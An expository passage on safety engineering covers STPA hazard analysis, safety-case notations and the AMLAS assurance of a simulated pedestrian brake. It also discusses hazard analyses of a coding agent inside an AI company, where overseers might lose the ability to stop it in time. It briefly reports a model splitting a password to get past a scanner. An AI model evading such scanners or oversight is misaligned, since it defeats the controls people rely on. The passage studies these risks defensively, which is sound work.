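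The analyst then turns each hazard into a constraint, for example that the car must keep enough room to stop for any pedestrian in its path. If the car comes too close anyway, a further constraint requires it to detect this and reduce the harm. Uber's rule against hard braking when a crash was unavoidable would have contradicted that further constraint, and an analyst could have found the contradiction on paper before anyone drove the car.

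The second step is to draw a diagram of who or what controls what, which Leveson and Thomas call the control structure. Commands go down the diagram and feedback goes up. In the braking car's diagram, the brakes are at the bottom. The braking program is above them. It commands the brakes and receives the detector's reports and the car's speed. The driver is above the program and can override it or switch it off. The carmaker is at the top, sending out software updates and receiving reports from the road.

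Each controller also has what the handbook calls a process model, its picture of the thing it controls, and an accident can follow when that picture is wrong. The handbook describes a Tupolev that landed in Moscow in 2012. It touched down so softly in a crosswind that the switches on its wheels did not register the landing, and the thrust reversers would not deploy. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual, so they applied high engine power to stop sooner. This pushed the aircraft forwards instead, and it ran into a highway embankment.

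Just drawing the diagram can reveal a missing line of feedback. If the braking car has no signal to warn the driver when the camera cannot see, the driver will keep believing the system is working. In Uber's car, the driver received no alert when the one-second delay began. The video of the driver was also a line of feedback to the company, but supervisors seldom used it.

In the third step, the analyst takes every command in the diagram and looks for circumstances in which it would be unsafe. STPA sorts these unsafe control actions into four types. For the program's command to brake fully, a short version might look like this:

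| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The program does not command braking when a pedestrian is in the car's path and a collision is close | Too little room to stop for a pedestrian |
| Given wrongly | The program commands full braking when nobody is ahead and a lorry is close behind | Hard braking in front of close traffic |
| Mistimed | The program commands braking only after the car has come too close to stop | Too little room to stop for a pedestrian |
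| Wrong duration | The program releases the brakes before the car has stopped | Too little room to stop for a pedestrian |

The last step in STPA is to work out how each unsafe action could happen. STPA calls these explanations loss scenarios. For example, the command to brake could come late if the program waits, to avoid needless braking, until the detector has reported a pedestrian in five images in a row. At ten images a second this takes about half a second, in which a car at 60 kilometres an hour covers about eight metres. If a man pushes a bicycle across the road, the detector may label him a pedestrian in some images and a cyclist in others. Each cyclist label restarts the count, so the car may reach him before the program brakes. A score for single images would not reveal this problem. Even a detector that labels 95% of images correctly would mislabel at least one image in about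 23% of five-image sequences, if its errors were independent.

The scenario leads to a requirement that the program count images in which something occupies the same place in the car's path, whatever the label, and command braking within half a second of the first detection. It also leads to a test in which engineers move dummies with bicycles, prams and wheelchairs across the car's path on a closed track, at dusk and away from crossings, and measure the time from first detection to the braking command.

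Releasing the brakes too early calls for a different kind of test. Suppose the pedestrian falls and drops below the camera's view just in front of the car. The detector correctly registers nobody in view, so the program releases the brakes. To prevent this, once full braking has begun, the program must hold it until the car stops or the driver deliberately overrides it. Engineers can test this by pulling a dummy out of the camera's view halfway through the braking and checking that the car still stops. No collection of separate street images could expose the fault, because the detector's output is correct throughout.

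Both requirements make the other hazard worse. A program that ignores labels will brake for more plastic bags, and one that always holds the brakes will turn a brief false alarm into a full stop in front of a lorry. So the team also needs to count needless braking in ordinary traffic and decide how much to accept. Uber faced the same trade-off when it removed its one-second delay after the crash. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* reports the company's statement that false alarms had not increased, but its cars were then driving at no more than 25 mph, so this is little evidence about false alarms on Tempe's 45 mph roads.

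Uber's delay fits the table as a late command, and its policy of not braking just to soften a crash fits as a missing one. But almost any crash will fit such a table once investigators have explained it. Before the crash, a team would have had to fill in a great many similar rows and then recognise that these ones mattered.

### Hazard analyses of frontier AI

STPA is attractive for systems built around frontier models because it does not require anyone to understand the inside of a neural network. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, point out that traditional methods have worked best on systems that behave mostly predictably and do not learn or develop new capabilities. They add that an AI model can be both controlled and a controller in the control structure: people control it when they train and supervise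 it, and it controls other things when it acts on what it has learned. It may cause a hazard even when it does exactly what its training led it to do.

Mylius found that four developers' safety frameworks contained no set method for identifying hazards, and tried STPA on a scenario in which an AI agent helping with research inside an AI company might send the company's confidential code to outsiders. Mylius listed six losses and drew on a threat model with 18 hazards, following one of them in the demonstration. For each command in the diagram, Mylius identified several unsafe control actions, many of which concerned the people and software around the model. For instance, a team might stop the agent too late, or a check might give false reassurance. Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss, which is a weaker claim than that a developer's own experts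 had missed them.

In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues applied three methods to one case, a coding agent inside a generic frontier AI company. They modelled the company on published safety frameworks, system cards and regulations, and gave it reasonable safeguards, including access controls, monitoring and human review of code. They wanted to know whether people could still lose the ability to restrain, check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

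Carlucci and colleagues used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) to examine the published plans. In this method, an analyst reads a plan as a description of who is responsible for what and looks for gaps. They found about 50 points on which the plans were incomplete or inconsistent. The plans described technical safeguards in some detail but often left out who maintains the policies behind them. For four important tasks, including reporting incidents and pausing or restricting the system, the plans named nobody to do the work. They also named somebody with the authority to widen the agent's use but nobody with the authority to narrow it. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may well have such people without saying so, but outsiders cannot check an arrangement that no document describes.

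STPA revealed problems of timing. In one example, the oversight team orders the agent to stop only after it has done the damage. The team may have recognised the problem but been held up by a slow approval procedure, or the warning may have been waiting in a queue. An evaluation of the model alone would reveal neither cause, because both arise in the organisation.

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) deals with ordinary variation in how people and machines work. Each departure from routine may be harmless, but several in the same direction can add up to a hazard even though nothing has failed. Carlucci and colleagues describe four ways this could happen. Staff under pressure to work faster might gradually loosen several safeguards at once, each for a good reason. A company might install a new model but keep the safeguards it had adjusted for the old one. As the agent writes more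 of the company's code, people might come to judge its later work against that code. And a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation of a change may only check whether the code matches the explanation, without forming an independent view of the code.

These hazards are plausible, and the danger of using old safeguards around a new model has at least one partial precedent: OpenAI's long-running model did things that evaluations suited to shorter tasks had not caught. But Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data and did not confirm that any of the hazards occurs in practice. Their use of FRAM was a particular stretch, as they acknowledge. FRAM is a method for observing how people actually work, and they had only documents about how people are supposed to work. It also assumes that everybody is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it would not suit an agent deliberately evading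 its safeguards. They discarded two early ideas, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it turned out to be ordinary software quality management.

The model still has to be tested. If the analysis shows that the company must be able to stop the agent within ten minutes, somebody has to find out how much damage the agent can do in that time. Carlucci and colleagues recommend doing both the analysis and the testing. They also suggest that companies measure how their safeguards perform over time, for instance by tracking the delay between a warning and a response, or the amount of code waiting for each human reviewer.

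### Whether STPA finds more

Leveson and Thomas write that many evaluations have compared their method, STPA, with fault trees, FMEA, HAZOP and similar techniques. They claim that in all of them STPA found every scenario the others found and many more, in less time and at less cost. The extra scenarios often involved software or occurred without any failure.

The handbook gives no figures or study designs for these comparisons and refers the reader to presentations at MIT's STPA workshops. The reported advantage is plausible, since analysts who look beyond broken parts should find more scenarios that involve no broken part. Its size is much harder to judge, because the count depends on how finely each team divides its scenarios, and a long list may include many that could never happen or that existing safeguards already prevent. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to give teams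 of similar skill the same system and the same time, and have people who did not know which method each team had used judge which scenarios mattered.

The handbook mentions one kind of evidence that avoids part of this problem. In some cases, there had been an accident that the analysts weren't told about, and only the STPA analysis found its cause. The findings can be checked against the actual cause, and the analysts cannot benefit from hindsight. But the handbook doesn't give the number of cases or any figures to support its claim that STPA is much cheaper.

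Google has tried STPA on the reliability of its own services. According to Mylius, two engineers worked part-time for five months and identified defects. Google judged that doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. If each engineer spent half their time on it, the pilot took five person-months, a small effort if Google's judgement is right. But this is a judgement about what would have happened, and it concerns service outages rather than injuries. The pilot also does not show whether the engineers would have found the same defects with another method, or simply by spending five months looking.

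### Cost, judgement and completeness

A full analysis can take much more work than a pilot. The commands in Mylius's demonstration are numbered up to at least 24, and checking each for four types of unsafe action means answering at least 96 questions before anyone works out a loss scenario. A developer that releases a new model every few months might have to revisit many of the answers each time. Mylius suggests that companies start with the losses they care about most, and that language models could do more of the routine work because the procedure is so regular. Carlucci and colleagues used one language model to propose loss scenarios and another to group them. They warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider and does not guarantee full coverage.

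Carlucci and colleagues expect that different analysts working from the same sources would draw different control structures and find different hazards. They consider this normal for qualitative methods, which are meant to make analysts' judgements visible so that others can check them. A reviewer can more easily point to a missing line in a diagram than to an omission in the minutes of a workshop.

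A developer could also give the same system to two separate teams and compare their lists. Suppose one team finds 40 scenarios and the other finds 30, with 20 in common. The second team has found half of the first team's scenarios. If it has also found half of all scenarios, there are 60 in total. The two lists together contain 50, so about ten are missing. The true number is probably higher, because some scenarios are hard for anyone to imagine and both teams will tend to miss them, much as separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

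No analyst can prove the list is complete. The handbook nearly promises completeness when it says that including software and people ensures the analysis covers all potential causes of a loss. Carlucci and colleagues call their results exploratory rather than exhaustive, which is the safer position. The four types of unsafe action cover the main ways one command can go wrong, but only for commands that somebody has put in the diagram. This limit matters especially for capable AI agents, because an agent may act in a way that the diagram doesn't include, as OpenAI's model did when it split a password to get past a scanner.

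Barrett and colleagues note further limits to their framework. They worked with a simple system in operation and did not fully address groups of AI agents or systems that modify their own training. They leave open whether the approach would work for AI far more capable than today's. They also do not try to settle whether anybody should build or release such a system, so a team could carry out every step of STPA correctly on a product it should have abandoned.

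Finding more hazards does not by itself prevent accidents either. Uber already knew that pedestrians might cross in the middle of the block, and covered this in its driver training. But it had not made handling them a software requirement, and nobody was making sure that the safety driver it relied on instead was watching the road. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to start reacting and prevent the crash. After the crash, Uber changed the software to allow for pedestrians outside crossings and to keep an object's history when its label changes. It then replayed the sensor data from that night through a later version, which recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began to brake more than four seconds before it.

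## Building the safety argument

The hazard analysis of the braking car produced a list of hazards, some requirements and several tests. The next task is to write the argument that connects these to the claim that the car is acceptably safe to sell. Engineers usually write it from the top down, starting with that claim.

### The top claim

"The automatic braking is safe" is a poor top claim because a reviewer cannot check it without knowing what counts as safe, for which use, and compared with what. A better claim might be that the braking system running software version 4.2 adds no more than a stated risk within its operational design domain.

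Lee and colleagues sort the claims in AI safety cases into types that roughly match these gaps. An absolute claim is that a system is acceptably safe for some purpose. A marginal claim is that it is at least as safe as an alternative, such as its previous version. A constrained claim holds only within stated limits, for instance when authorised staff use a model on text from internal sources. A capability-limited claim relies on the system being unable to do something. For example, the braking system cannot steer, so its makers need not show that it won't swerve into a cyclist.

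Narrowing the intended use makes a safety claim easier to support, but it means other claims are needed. If the claim excludes snow, the carmaker must also show that the system switches itself off in snow, or that drivers will know not to rely on it then.

### How safe is safe enough

British safety law requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, a test that offshore operators have had to meet since the 1990s. Courts read this as a duty to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a radar unit would add £50 to the cost of each of 200,000 cars, or £10 million in total. If it would prevent ten deaths, at £1 million each, the carmaker could hardly refuse on grounds of cost, but it could if the unit would prevent only one minor injury. The advantage of this rule is that a developer can't stop at a target while a cheap improvement is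 available. But the rule depends on estimates of cost and benefit that the developer usually makes, and it gives testers no number to aim for.

Another criterion is that the system be no worse than a human or an existing system. This comparison is easy to understand, and it accounts for the lives that can be lost by rejecting an imperfect system when the present arrangement is more dangerous. But choosing the comparator is difficult. The average for human drivers includes drunk drivers, and a system that kills fewer people overall could still kill more wheelchair users. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that comparative claims often rested on a baseline whose safety nobody had established. If each release is allowed to be 5% riskier than the last, the tenth release after the original could be 63% riskier than the original.

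A fixed numerical limit, like aviation's one in a billion per flight hour, is the easiest to check. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, explains that ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, requires numerical acceptance criteria. He writes the condition for a learned system in a form that amounts to this:

P(the output meets its guarantees, given that the situation meets the assumptions) ≥ the acceptance criterion

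For the pedestrian detector, the assumptions would include the type of street and the light, and the guarantees would include the distance at which it must detect someone. The probability depends on the operational profile of real driving. Burton accepts that nobody can know this profile perfectly. Suppose the detector misses 0.01% of pedestrians by day and 1% at dusk. If a tenth of the test images show dusk, the overall miss rate is 0.109%, which is within a limit of 0.2%. But if three-tenths of real encounters happen at dusk, the true rate is 0.307%, which exceeds the limit.

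A developer can combine the three criteria by staying within a fixed limit, checking that the system is no worse than what it replaces, and then making every further improvement that is reasonably practicable.

### Toulmin's model and the two notations

In 1958 the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed a model of everyday argument that safety engineers later borrowed. Suppose an engineer claims that a car will brake in time on city streets. The grounds for this claim are that the car braked in time in 600 trials on a track. The warrant is the rule that connects the grounds to the claim, here that behaviour on the track is a good guide to behaviour on the street. Backing is support for the warrant, such as a comparison of the trials with recordings of real crossings. A qualifier, such as "very probably", gives the strength of the claim, and a rebuttal is an exception to it, such as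 a pedestrian carrying a mattress.

People often leave the warrant unstated because they expect the listener to infer it. This is dangerous in a safety argument, since the engineer and the reviewer may infer different warrants, or not think about the warrant at all.

Researchers at the University of York drew on Toulmin when they created Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British association, now maintains the definition in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). A GSN diagram has six main elements. A goal is a claim, and a solution is a reference to a piece of evidence. A strategy explains how a set of lower goals supports the goal above them. Context gives definitions and limits. An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported, and a justification gives the reason for a choice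 of wording or approach. Solid arrowheads mark support, and hollow ones mark context. Arrows may not form a loop, because a claim would then support itself.

Drawing an argument in GSN lets readers see what the author is asserting, so that they can dispute it, but SCSC stresses that it does not make the argument true.

The other common notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), comes from Adelard, a British safety consultancy. A claim must be a statement that is either true or false, and Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* gives the example "Unit testing is complete". CAE differs from GSN mainly in how it links a claim to its support. A GSN strategy only describes the reasoning, and deleting it should not change the argument. In CAE, the argument is the rule that justifies moving from the evidence to the claim, much like Toulmin's warrant.

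Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a set of templates that Adelard wrote for Dstl, a British defence laboratory, describe five standard building blocks for CAE. Adelard identified them by studying real safety cases. Each block comes with a side claim, which has to be true for the step to work:

| Block | Use in the braking car's safety case | What the side claim must establish |
|---|---|---|
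| Decomposition | Split a claim about all hazards into one claim for each | The list of hazards is complete |
| Substitution | Replace a claim about the cars on sale with one about the test cars | The two are the same in every respect that affects braking |
| Concretion | Replace "brakes in time" with "commands full braking within half a second" | Half a second is soon enough |
| Calculation or proof | Work out the stopping distance from speed, delay and grip | The formula and the figures in it are right |
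| Evidence incorporation | Use the trial report to support a claim about what happened on the track | The report is trustworthy and concerns the right version |

Bloomfield and colleagues often omit the side claims from their diagrams to save space, but say that a real case would have to spell them out and justify them.

### One branch for the braking car

The following branch uses GSN's elements, with indentation in place of arrows. It runs from the top claim to one set of test results, and the other branches are undeveloped.

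- **Goal:** The automatic braking, in software version 4.2, is acceptably safe in its intended use.
  - **Context:** Paved city streets, up to 60 kilometres an hour, daylight or working street lamps, no snow.
  - **Context:** "Acceptably safe" means that the risk from each hazard is within the limit in the carmaker's risk criteria.
  - **Strategy:** Argue over each hazard in the hazard analysis.
    - **Assumption:** The analysis found all credible hazards.
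    - **Goal:** The risk that the car has too little room to stop for a pedestrian is within its limit.
      - **Strategy:** Argue over each stage between a pedestrian's appearance and full braking.
        - **Goal:** The detector reports pedestrians in plain view by the time they are 40 metres ahead. (Undeveloped)
        - **Goal:** In at least 99.5% of encounters, the program commands full braking within half a second of the first report.
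          - **Justification:** At 60 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 8 metres in half a second and needs about 28 more to stop on a wet road.
          - **Goal:** On the track, version 4.2 commanded full braking within half a second in all 600 runs.
            - **Solution:** Track trial report, section 5.
          - **Goal:** The 600 runs are a fair sample of how pedestrians enter the car's path on these streets. **(The step that a bare test report leaves out)**
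            - **Solution:** Comparison of the runs with video of real crossings.
    - **Goal:** The risk from hard braking in front of close traffic is within its limit. (Undeveloped)

A bare test report contains only the result of the 600 runs. By the zero-failure bound, 600 passes give 95% confidence that the program is late less than 0.5% of the time, but only for encounters like those on the track. Applying the result to the streets depends on the goal about a fair sample, which needs its own evidence.

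This goal would be hard to support. The engineers chose how the dummies moved, and the dummies do not stop halfway across the road and turn back. If the video shows that real pedestrians often do, the carmaker can run more trials or weaken its claim. SCSC advises authors to establish what the evidence can support, reword the claim to match, and then work up the diagram, checking whether each claim above must also change.

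Developers with a large collection of test results can also build an argument from the bottom up. They write down exactly what each result shows, then look for larger claims that several results support together. SCSC recommends this for projects that have many safety reports but no explanation of what the reports demonstrate, as is the case in much test-driven practice. It also says that only experienced authors should try it, and that they should check every new claim from the top down. Authors working from the bottom up may be tempted to write whatever claim fits the available evidence. For example, a carmaker with 100,000 daytime images might claim excellent performance by day and fail to address performance at dusk.

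### Three faults and where they show

The first fault is a vague claim, recognisable by an elastic word with no context. Suppose the author had written that the program commands braking "in a timely manner in normal traffic". SCSC lists "timely" and "normal" among the words that mean almost nothing until someone defines them in terms a reader can verify. One engineer might take "timely" to mean half a second and another a second and a half, a difference of about 17 metres at 60 kilometres an hour. Burton points out that even "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too loose. The claim must specify who counts as a pedestrian, how far away and how well hidden they may be, and how many misses in a row the system can tolerate. An author can also make the context too narrow, as in SCSC's example, "The system is safe on Tuesdays".

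The braking branch above contains the second fault, a decomposition that leaves something out. Its parent goal covers any pedestrian for whom the car may have too little room to stop. The goals underneath cover only pedestrians in plain view at 40 metres and the program's response after the first report. Neither covers a child who runs out from behind a parked van 15 metres ahead, so the detector and the program could both meet their goals and the car would still hit the child. A reviewer can find this kind of fault by comparing the wording of each goal with the wording below it and looking for cases that the lower wording omits. The carmaker could then add a goal about hidden pedestrians, or estimate that risk and count it against the limit.

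The third fault is evidence about a different version. Suppose the carmaker retrains the detector after the trials and calls the result version 4.3. An author updates the version number in the top goal but leaves the rest of the branch alone, so the goal is about version 4.3 and the solution at the bottom is still about version 4.2. Readers can see the mismatch only if the author has put a version number on both. An engineer may be able to show that a change to hand-written software did not touch the braking code, but cannot easily do the same for a retrained network.

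### What each kind of evidence can carry

The track trials show what the braking system did in known conditions. Other parts of the argument call for other kinds of evidence.

A mathematical proof can cover cases that nobody would think to test. Engineers could probably prove that, once full braking has begun, the hand-written program never releases the brakes until the car stops or the driver overrides it. This would hold for every sequence of detector reports, including the one in which the pedestrian falls out of view. But the proof concerns a mathematical description of the program, so the engineers must also show that the code in the car matches that description. They cannot prove that the detector recognises every pedestrian, because they have no complete definition of a pedestrian to put in the proof. They can sometimes prove a narrower claim, that no change below a certain size to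 a particular image would alter a neural network's output. This is useful against camera noise but gives little assurance about a kind of pedestrian who was missing from the training images.

A field record comes from real streets and real drivers, which makes it more relevant than a track trial. However, it tends to cover older versions of the system, and it can miss the most important failure. The car can log every time it brakes when nobody is there, but it doesn't record a pedestrian it never detected unless there was a crash or somebody reviewed the video.

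Records of process show how people did the work. In an example from SCSC, the conclusions of a fault tree report support a claim about how often a hazard occurs, and its introduction supports a claim that the analysts followed the company's standard. The second claim is a reason to trust the first, but it does not show that the hazard is rare. Process records are therefore most useful for supporting other evidence, for instance by showing that the people who marked the training images had proper instructions. Lee and colleagues describe a type of argument that relies on them far more heavily, in which a system is acceptable because it follows a safety framework and "no system that follows this framework poses unacceptable risks". That premise would need stronger evidence than most frameworks have.

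Several pieces of evidence support a claim better than one only if they can fail independently. For example, if a simulator and track trials use the same mistaken list of ways people cross a road, their agreement adds little support.

### Tracing a learned component's failures to their causes

For a learned component, Burton suggests organising the evidence around how failures happen. In his model, a limitation in the training data or the design leaves the trained network with a weakness. A particular input exposes the weakness and produces a wrong output, which becomes a dangerous failure if nothing later in the system corrects it. In the braking car, the training images might include few wheelchair users, so the detector misses one at dusk. The car then fails to brake unless a check against radar catches the error.

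Burton then distinguishes four categories of evidence. The first is direct measurement of the failure rate, which he expects to be insufficient by itself for most safety uses. The second is evidence about particular weaknesses, including how errors are distributed. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 5% of images. If the misses are independent, it will miss the pedestrian in five given images in a row about once in 3.2 million times. But if it misses the same people in successive images because of their dark coats, five misses in a row could be almost as common as one. The failure rate is 5% in both cases, but a car relying on the detector is likely to hit someone only in the second.

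The third category concerns safeguards during operation, which developers judge by the share of errors the safeguards catch. Burton argues that developers should calculate this share separately for each kind of error. Suppose that in every 10,000 encounters the detector misses eight people in dark clothing and two who are half hidden by parked vans. If radar catches 95% of the first group and 10% of the second, 2.2 misses remain, and 1.8 of them involve parked vans. The radar catches 78% of misses overall, but it would catch a much smaller share on a street lined with vans.

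The last category covers changes to the design, such as collecting more images of wheelchair users or restricting the car to better-lit streets. Developers repeat the cycle until the argument is convincing. Burton expects that for many applications the argument will never be convincing unless developers also restrict what the system is used for.

His model gives each test a clear purpose, because developers must state which weakness the test is meant to detect and how that weakness could hurt someone. But it does not specify how much evidence is enough. His example of a pedestrian detector leaves the important numbers blank, and estimating the real failure rate from the evidence still requires judgement. Burton complained in 2022 that safety engineers had written argument structures without saying what evidence would satisfy them, while machine learning researchers had improved individual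 measures without showing that these made anything safe.

### Templates, and what they cannot supply

Writing every safety argument from scratch is slow, and much of the structure recurs. A template is a ready-made argument with blanks to fill in. The templates by Bloomfield and colleagues cover requirements, hazard analysis, a learned sensor, a monitor for the learned component, and changes to the system over time. For the sensor, they base the case for confidence partly on real and simulated trials and partly on how people developed the sensor.

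Bloomfield and colleagues designed their templates to help users build an argument, because they thought templates that only need details filled in were unsuitable for autonomous systems. Each structure comes with a discussion of the reasoning and a list of likely objections. One recurring step replaces the claim that a component has some property, such as adequate reliability, with the claim that it meets a set of requirements. This step depends on a side claim that the requirements are well defined, complete and valid. A carmaker that used it would have to consider whether its written requirements covered pedestrians away from crossings, whose omission was behind the Tempe crash.

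Templates can remind writers of points they might forget, and a familiar structure helps reviewers find their way around more quickly. Lee and colleagues published a set of templates for AI systems in 2026. Writers using them must name any comparator or threshold, say what makes the evidence good enough, and list the changes that would require a new assessment. These requirements address weaknesses the team had found in the 112 studies.

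But a completed template can still contain a bad argument. In one of Lee and colleagues' illustrations, a system for evaluating documents is judged "acceptable and safe" because it has passed checks on policy, testing, access controls and monitoring. This follows only if the four checks cover everything that could go wrong, which the illustration does not establish. Templates filled in from a table can also be ambiguous because, as SCSC notes, a reader may be unable to tell whether an empty row means that nothing was needed or that somebody forgot to fill it in.

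Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, offer two safety argument templates for a new kind of learned system, a car that takes spoken or written instructions from its passengers. One is for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions, such as an instruction to reverse when somebody is standing behind it, and the other is for arguing that it accepts safe ones. They divide the argument among nine driving situations, including changing lanes, overtaking and reversing, and apply it to SimLingo, a research system that drives only in a simulator.

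The templates cover a hazard that older ones for driving systems do not address, but they can also steer users away from combinations of situations. For example, an instruction to overtake at an intersection belongs to two of the nine situations, and a team that worked through the list one situation at a time might never consider them together. Yu and colleagues used the method to produce a safety case, but they wrote it themselves and did not compare it with one that another team had written without the templates, so their study does not show that the method produces a better safety case.

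The written procedure ends with finding suitable evidence in the system's documents for each of the lowest goals. It has no instruction for cases where none exists. A team in a hurry could attach the nearest available test report, and the finished diagram would look the same as one with proper support.

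## Assuring a learned component: AMLAS and the road-vehicle standards

A team that follows Yu and colleagues' procedure writes its argument first and looks for evidence afterwards. AMLAS, the University of York's method for learned components, connects argument and evidence from the start. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages and lists what developers must produce in each. It is mainly for components that learn from labelled examples before release, such as the pedestrian detector.

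| Stage | What goes in | What developers must produce | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The system's safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component | The safety requirements that fall to the component | The component meets those requirements in the stated surroundings |
| Safety requirements | The requirements that fall to the component | Measurable requirements for the model, and a check that they are the right ones | The measurable requirements capture what the system needs |
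| Data management | The measurable requirements | Data requirements and a justification for them; separate data for development, internal testing and verification; a log of how the team made the data; a check of the data | The data are sufficient |
| Model learning | The measurable requirements; development and internal test data | The model; a log of design decisions; internal test results | The team developed the model in a suitable way |
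| Model verification | The model; the measurable requirements; data the developers have not seen | Independent results for every requirement; a log of the tests | The model meets each requirement on new inputs |
| Deployment | The model; the system's safety requirements; descriptions of the system and its surroundings; operating scenarios | Results of tests on the whole system; a log of the errors to expect | The component still meets its requirements once installed and in use |

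At the end of each stage, the team fills in an argument template in GSN. Teams may have to repeat stages several times. For example, if verification shows that the detector fails at dusk, they may need more images of dusk or a different requirement.

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied all six stages of AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency brake that exists only in a driving simulator. They believe theirs was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS outside the York team that developed it, although that team gave them a workshop. They published the code, data and whole safety case, so outsiders can check the work in unusual detail.

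### From two hazards to numerical limits

SMIRK uses radar to track objects ahead. When an object is less than four seconds from a collision, the software sends the latest camera image to a neural network that detects pedestrians. A second network, the anomaly filter, rejects objects that look unlike the training data, and hand-written rules reject physical impossibilities such as a flying pedestrian. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

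The intended use is narrow. The car drives at up to 70 kilometres an hour on a rural road between green fields, in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at constant speed. Borg and colleagues chose these conditions to make a complete safety case feasible, but the case still contains 34 items of evidence and argument.

In a workshop for the scoping stage, the team identified two hazards. The car might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard but one the driver could control by braking, whereas a driver could do nothing about ghost braking.

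The component may miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and make no more than one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres. Other requirements cover sequences of images, how accurately the component locates pedestrians and how fast it processes images. It must also recognise pedestrians of any size or appearance in any upright pose, but a pedestrian lying in the road is outside its scope.

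Each limit can be traced to a hazard, which a single accuracy score doesn't allow, but the size of the limits has a weaker basis. Borg and colleagues took one of them, an accuracy of 93%, from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance, then checked that it was feasible and that the system worked with it. They did not derive it from an acceptable number of injuries, and could hardly have done so, because their one requirement for the whole system, to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, includes no failure rate. Hawkins and colleagues say it is important for the system's safety requirements to state how much risk is acceptable.

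The tolerance for misses also relies heavily on the driver. Rueß and Burton argue in *Safe AI* (2022) that emergency braking has to work without human help because it must react faster than a person can. In Tempe the driver had time to react but was not watching the road. Hawkins and colleagues tell teams to allow for automation bias, people's tendency to trust automation too much, when deciding how much to require of the learned component.

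### What counts as enough data

AMLAS requires the data to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Relevant data match the intended use, so a detector for cars should not learn from aerial photographs. Complete data cover the range of conditions, and accurate data have the right labels. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which the same model made 30% fewer errors after three specialists settled their disagreements over labels by discussion instead of majority vote. Balance concerns how the examples divide among groups. A DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney injury, for example, was trained on data in which 93.6% of the patients were male.

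SMIRK has 20 data requirements under these headings. The images must show pedestrians at distances from 10 to 100 metres, from every angle, at speeds from standing still to 15 kilometres an hour, and sometimes partly hidden. The box that marks each pedestrian must be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. The data must include enough images of each sex and of different ages. The team then used a script to generate the data, with eight simulated people in 616 scenarios each and five plain shapes, such as cones and cubes, in 20 each.

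The team compared the mix of people in the SMIRK data with Swedish accident statistics. Children and teenagers make up 23% of the population, 27% of pedestrians in accidents and 12% of those killed. The team aimed to roughly match the mix of people killed, but added more women for fairness. Children make up 12.5% of the SMIRK data.

The data are balanced as a whole, but the development data, from which the network learned, are not. Because the simulator offered little variety, the team kept each simulated person in a single data set to avoid testing the network on people it had already seen. The development data contain two men and one woman, all adults in ordinary or business clothes. The only child and the only construction worker appear in the verification data. This separation makes the test harder and more trustworthy, but it also means that the network learned to recognise pedestrians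 without seeing any children.

The team justified the data requirements with a formal inspection. Reviewers from the partner organisations read the document separately, compared their findings at a meeting and checked the corrections. This is a good way to find omissions, but it is evidence only that informed people thought the requirements were adequate. A network trained on such data may still be unsafe.

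### Results by requirement and by pedestrian

A separate company in the project, which had taken no part in developing the model, ran the verification. Its results covered 208,884 images:

| Requirement | Limit | Without the anomaly filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
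| False detections per 100 images within 80 metres | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 metres | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The filter slightly lowers the network's accuracy. It cuts false detections from twice what the requirement allows to well below that limit, but with the filter the network misses about 18 times as many pedestrians at close range.

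Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but the last row shows that it fails one. In 99% of five-image sequences, the component must not miss a pedestrian more than once, so at most 1% of sequences may fail. The team instead tested against a limit of 3%. The complete component failed in 2.3% of sequences, so it passed the test but does not meet the requirement as written. Readers can find this discrepancy only because the team published both the requirement and the test limit.

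AMLAS also requires verification to cover the conditions that matter for safety, and the SMIRK team broke down its results by distance, speed, visibility and type of person. The following miss rates, calculated from the published counts, cover all distances:

| Pedestrian | Missed without the filter | Missed with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| Male construction worker | 0.08% | 3.8% |
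| Child | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Anyone partly outside the picture | 16.0% | 21.9% |

The child appears to be in more danger than the worker largely because the misses include images from beyond the range the requirements cover. With the filter on, the component missed the child in 4,329 images, and 4,035 of these were from more than 80 metres away, where a child occupies very few pixels. Within 80 metres, it missed the child in only about 0.6% of images.

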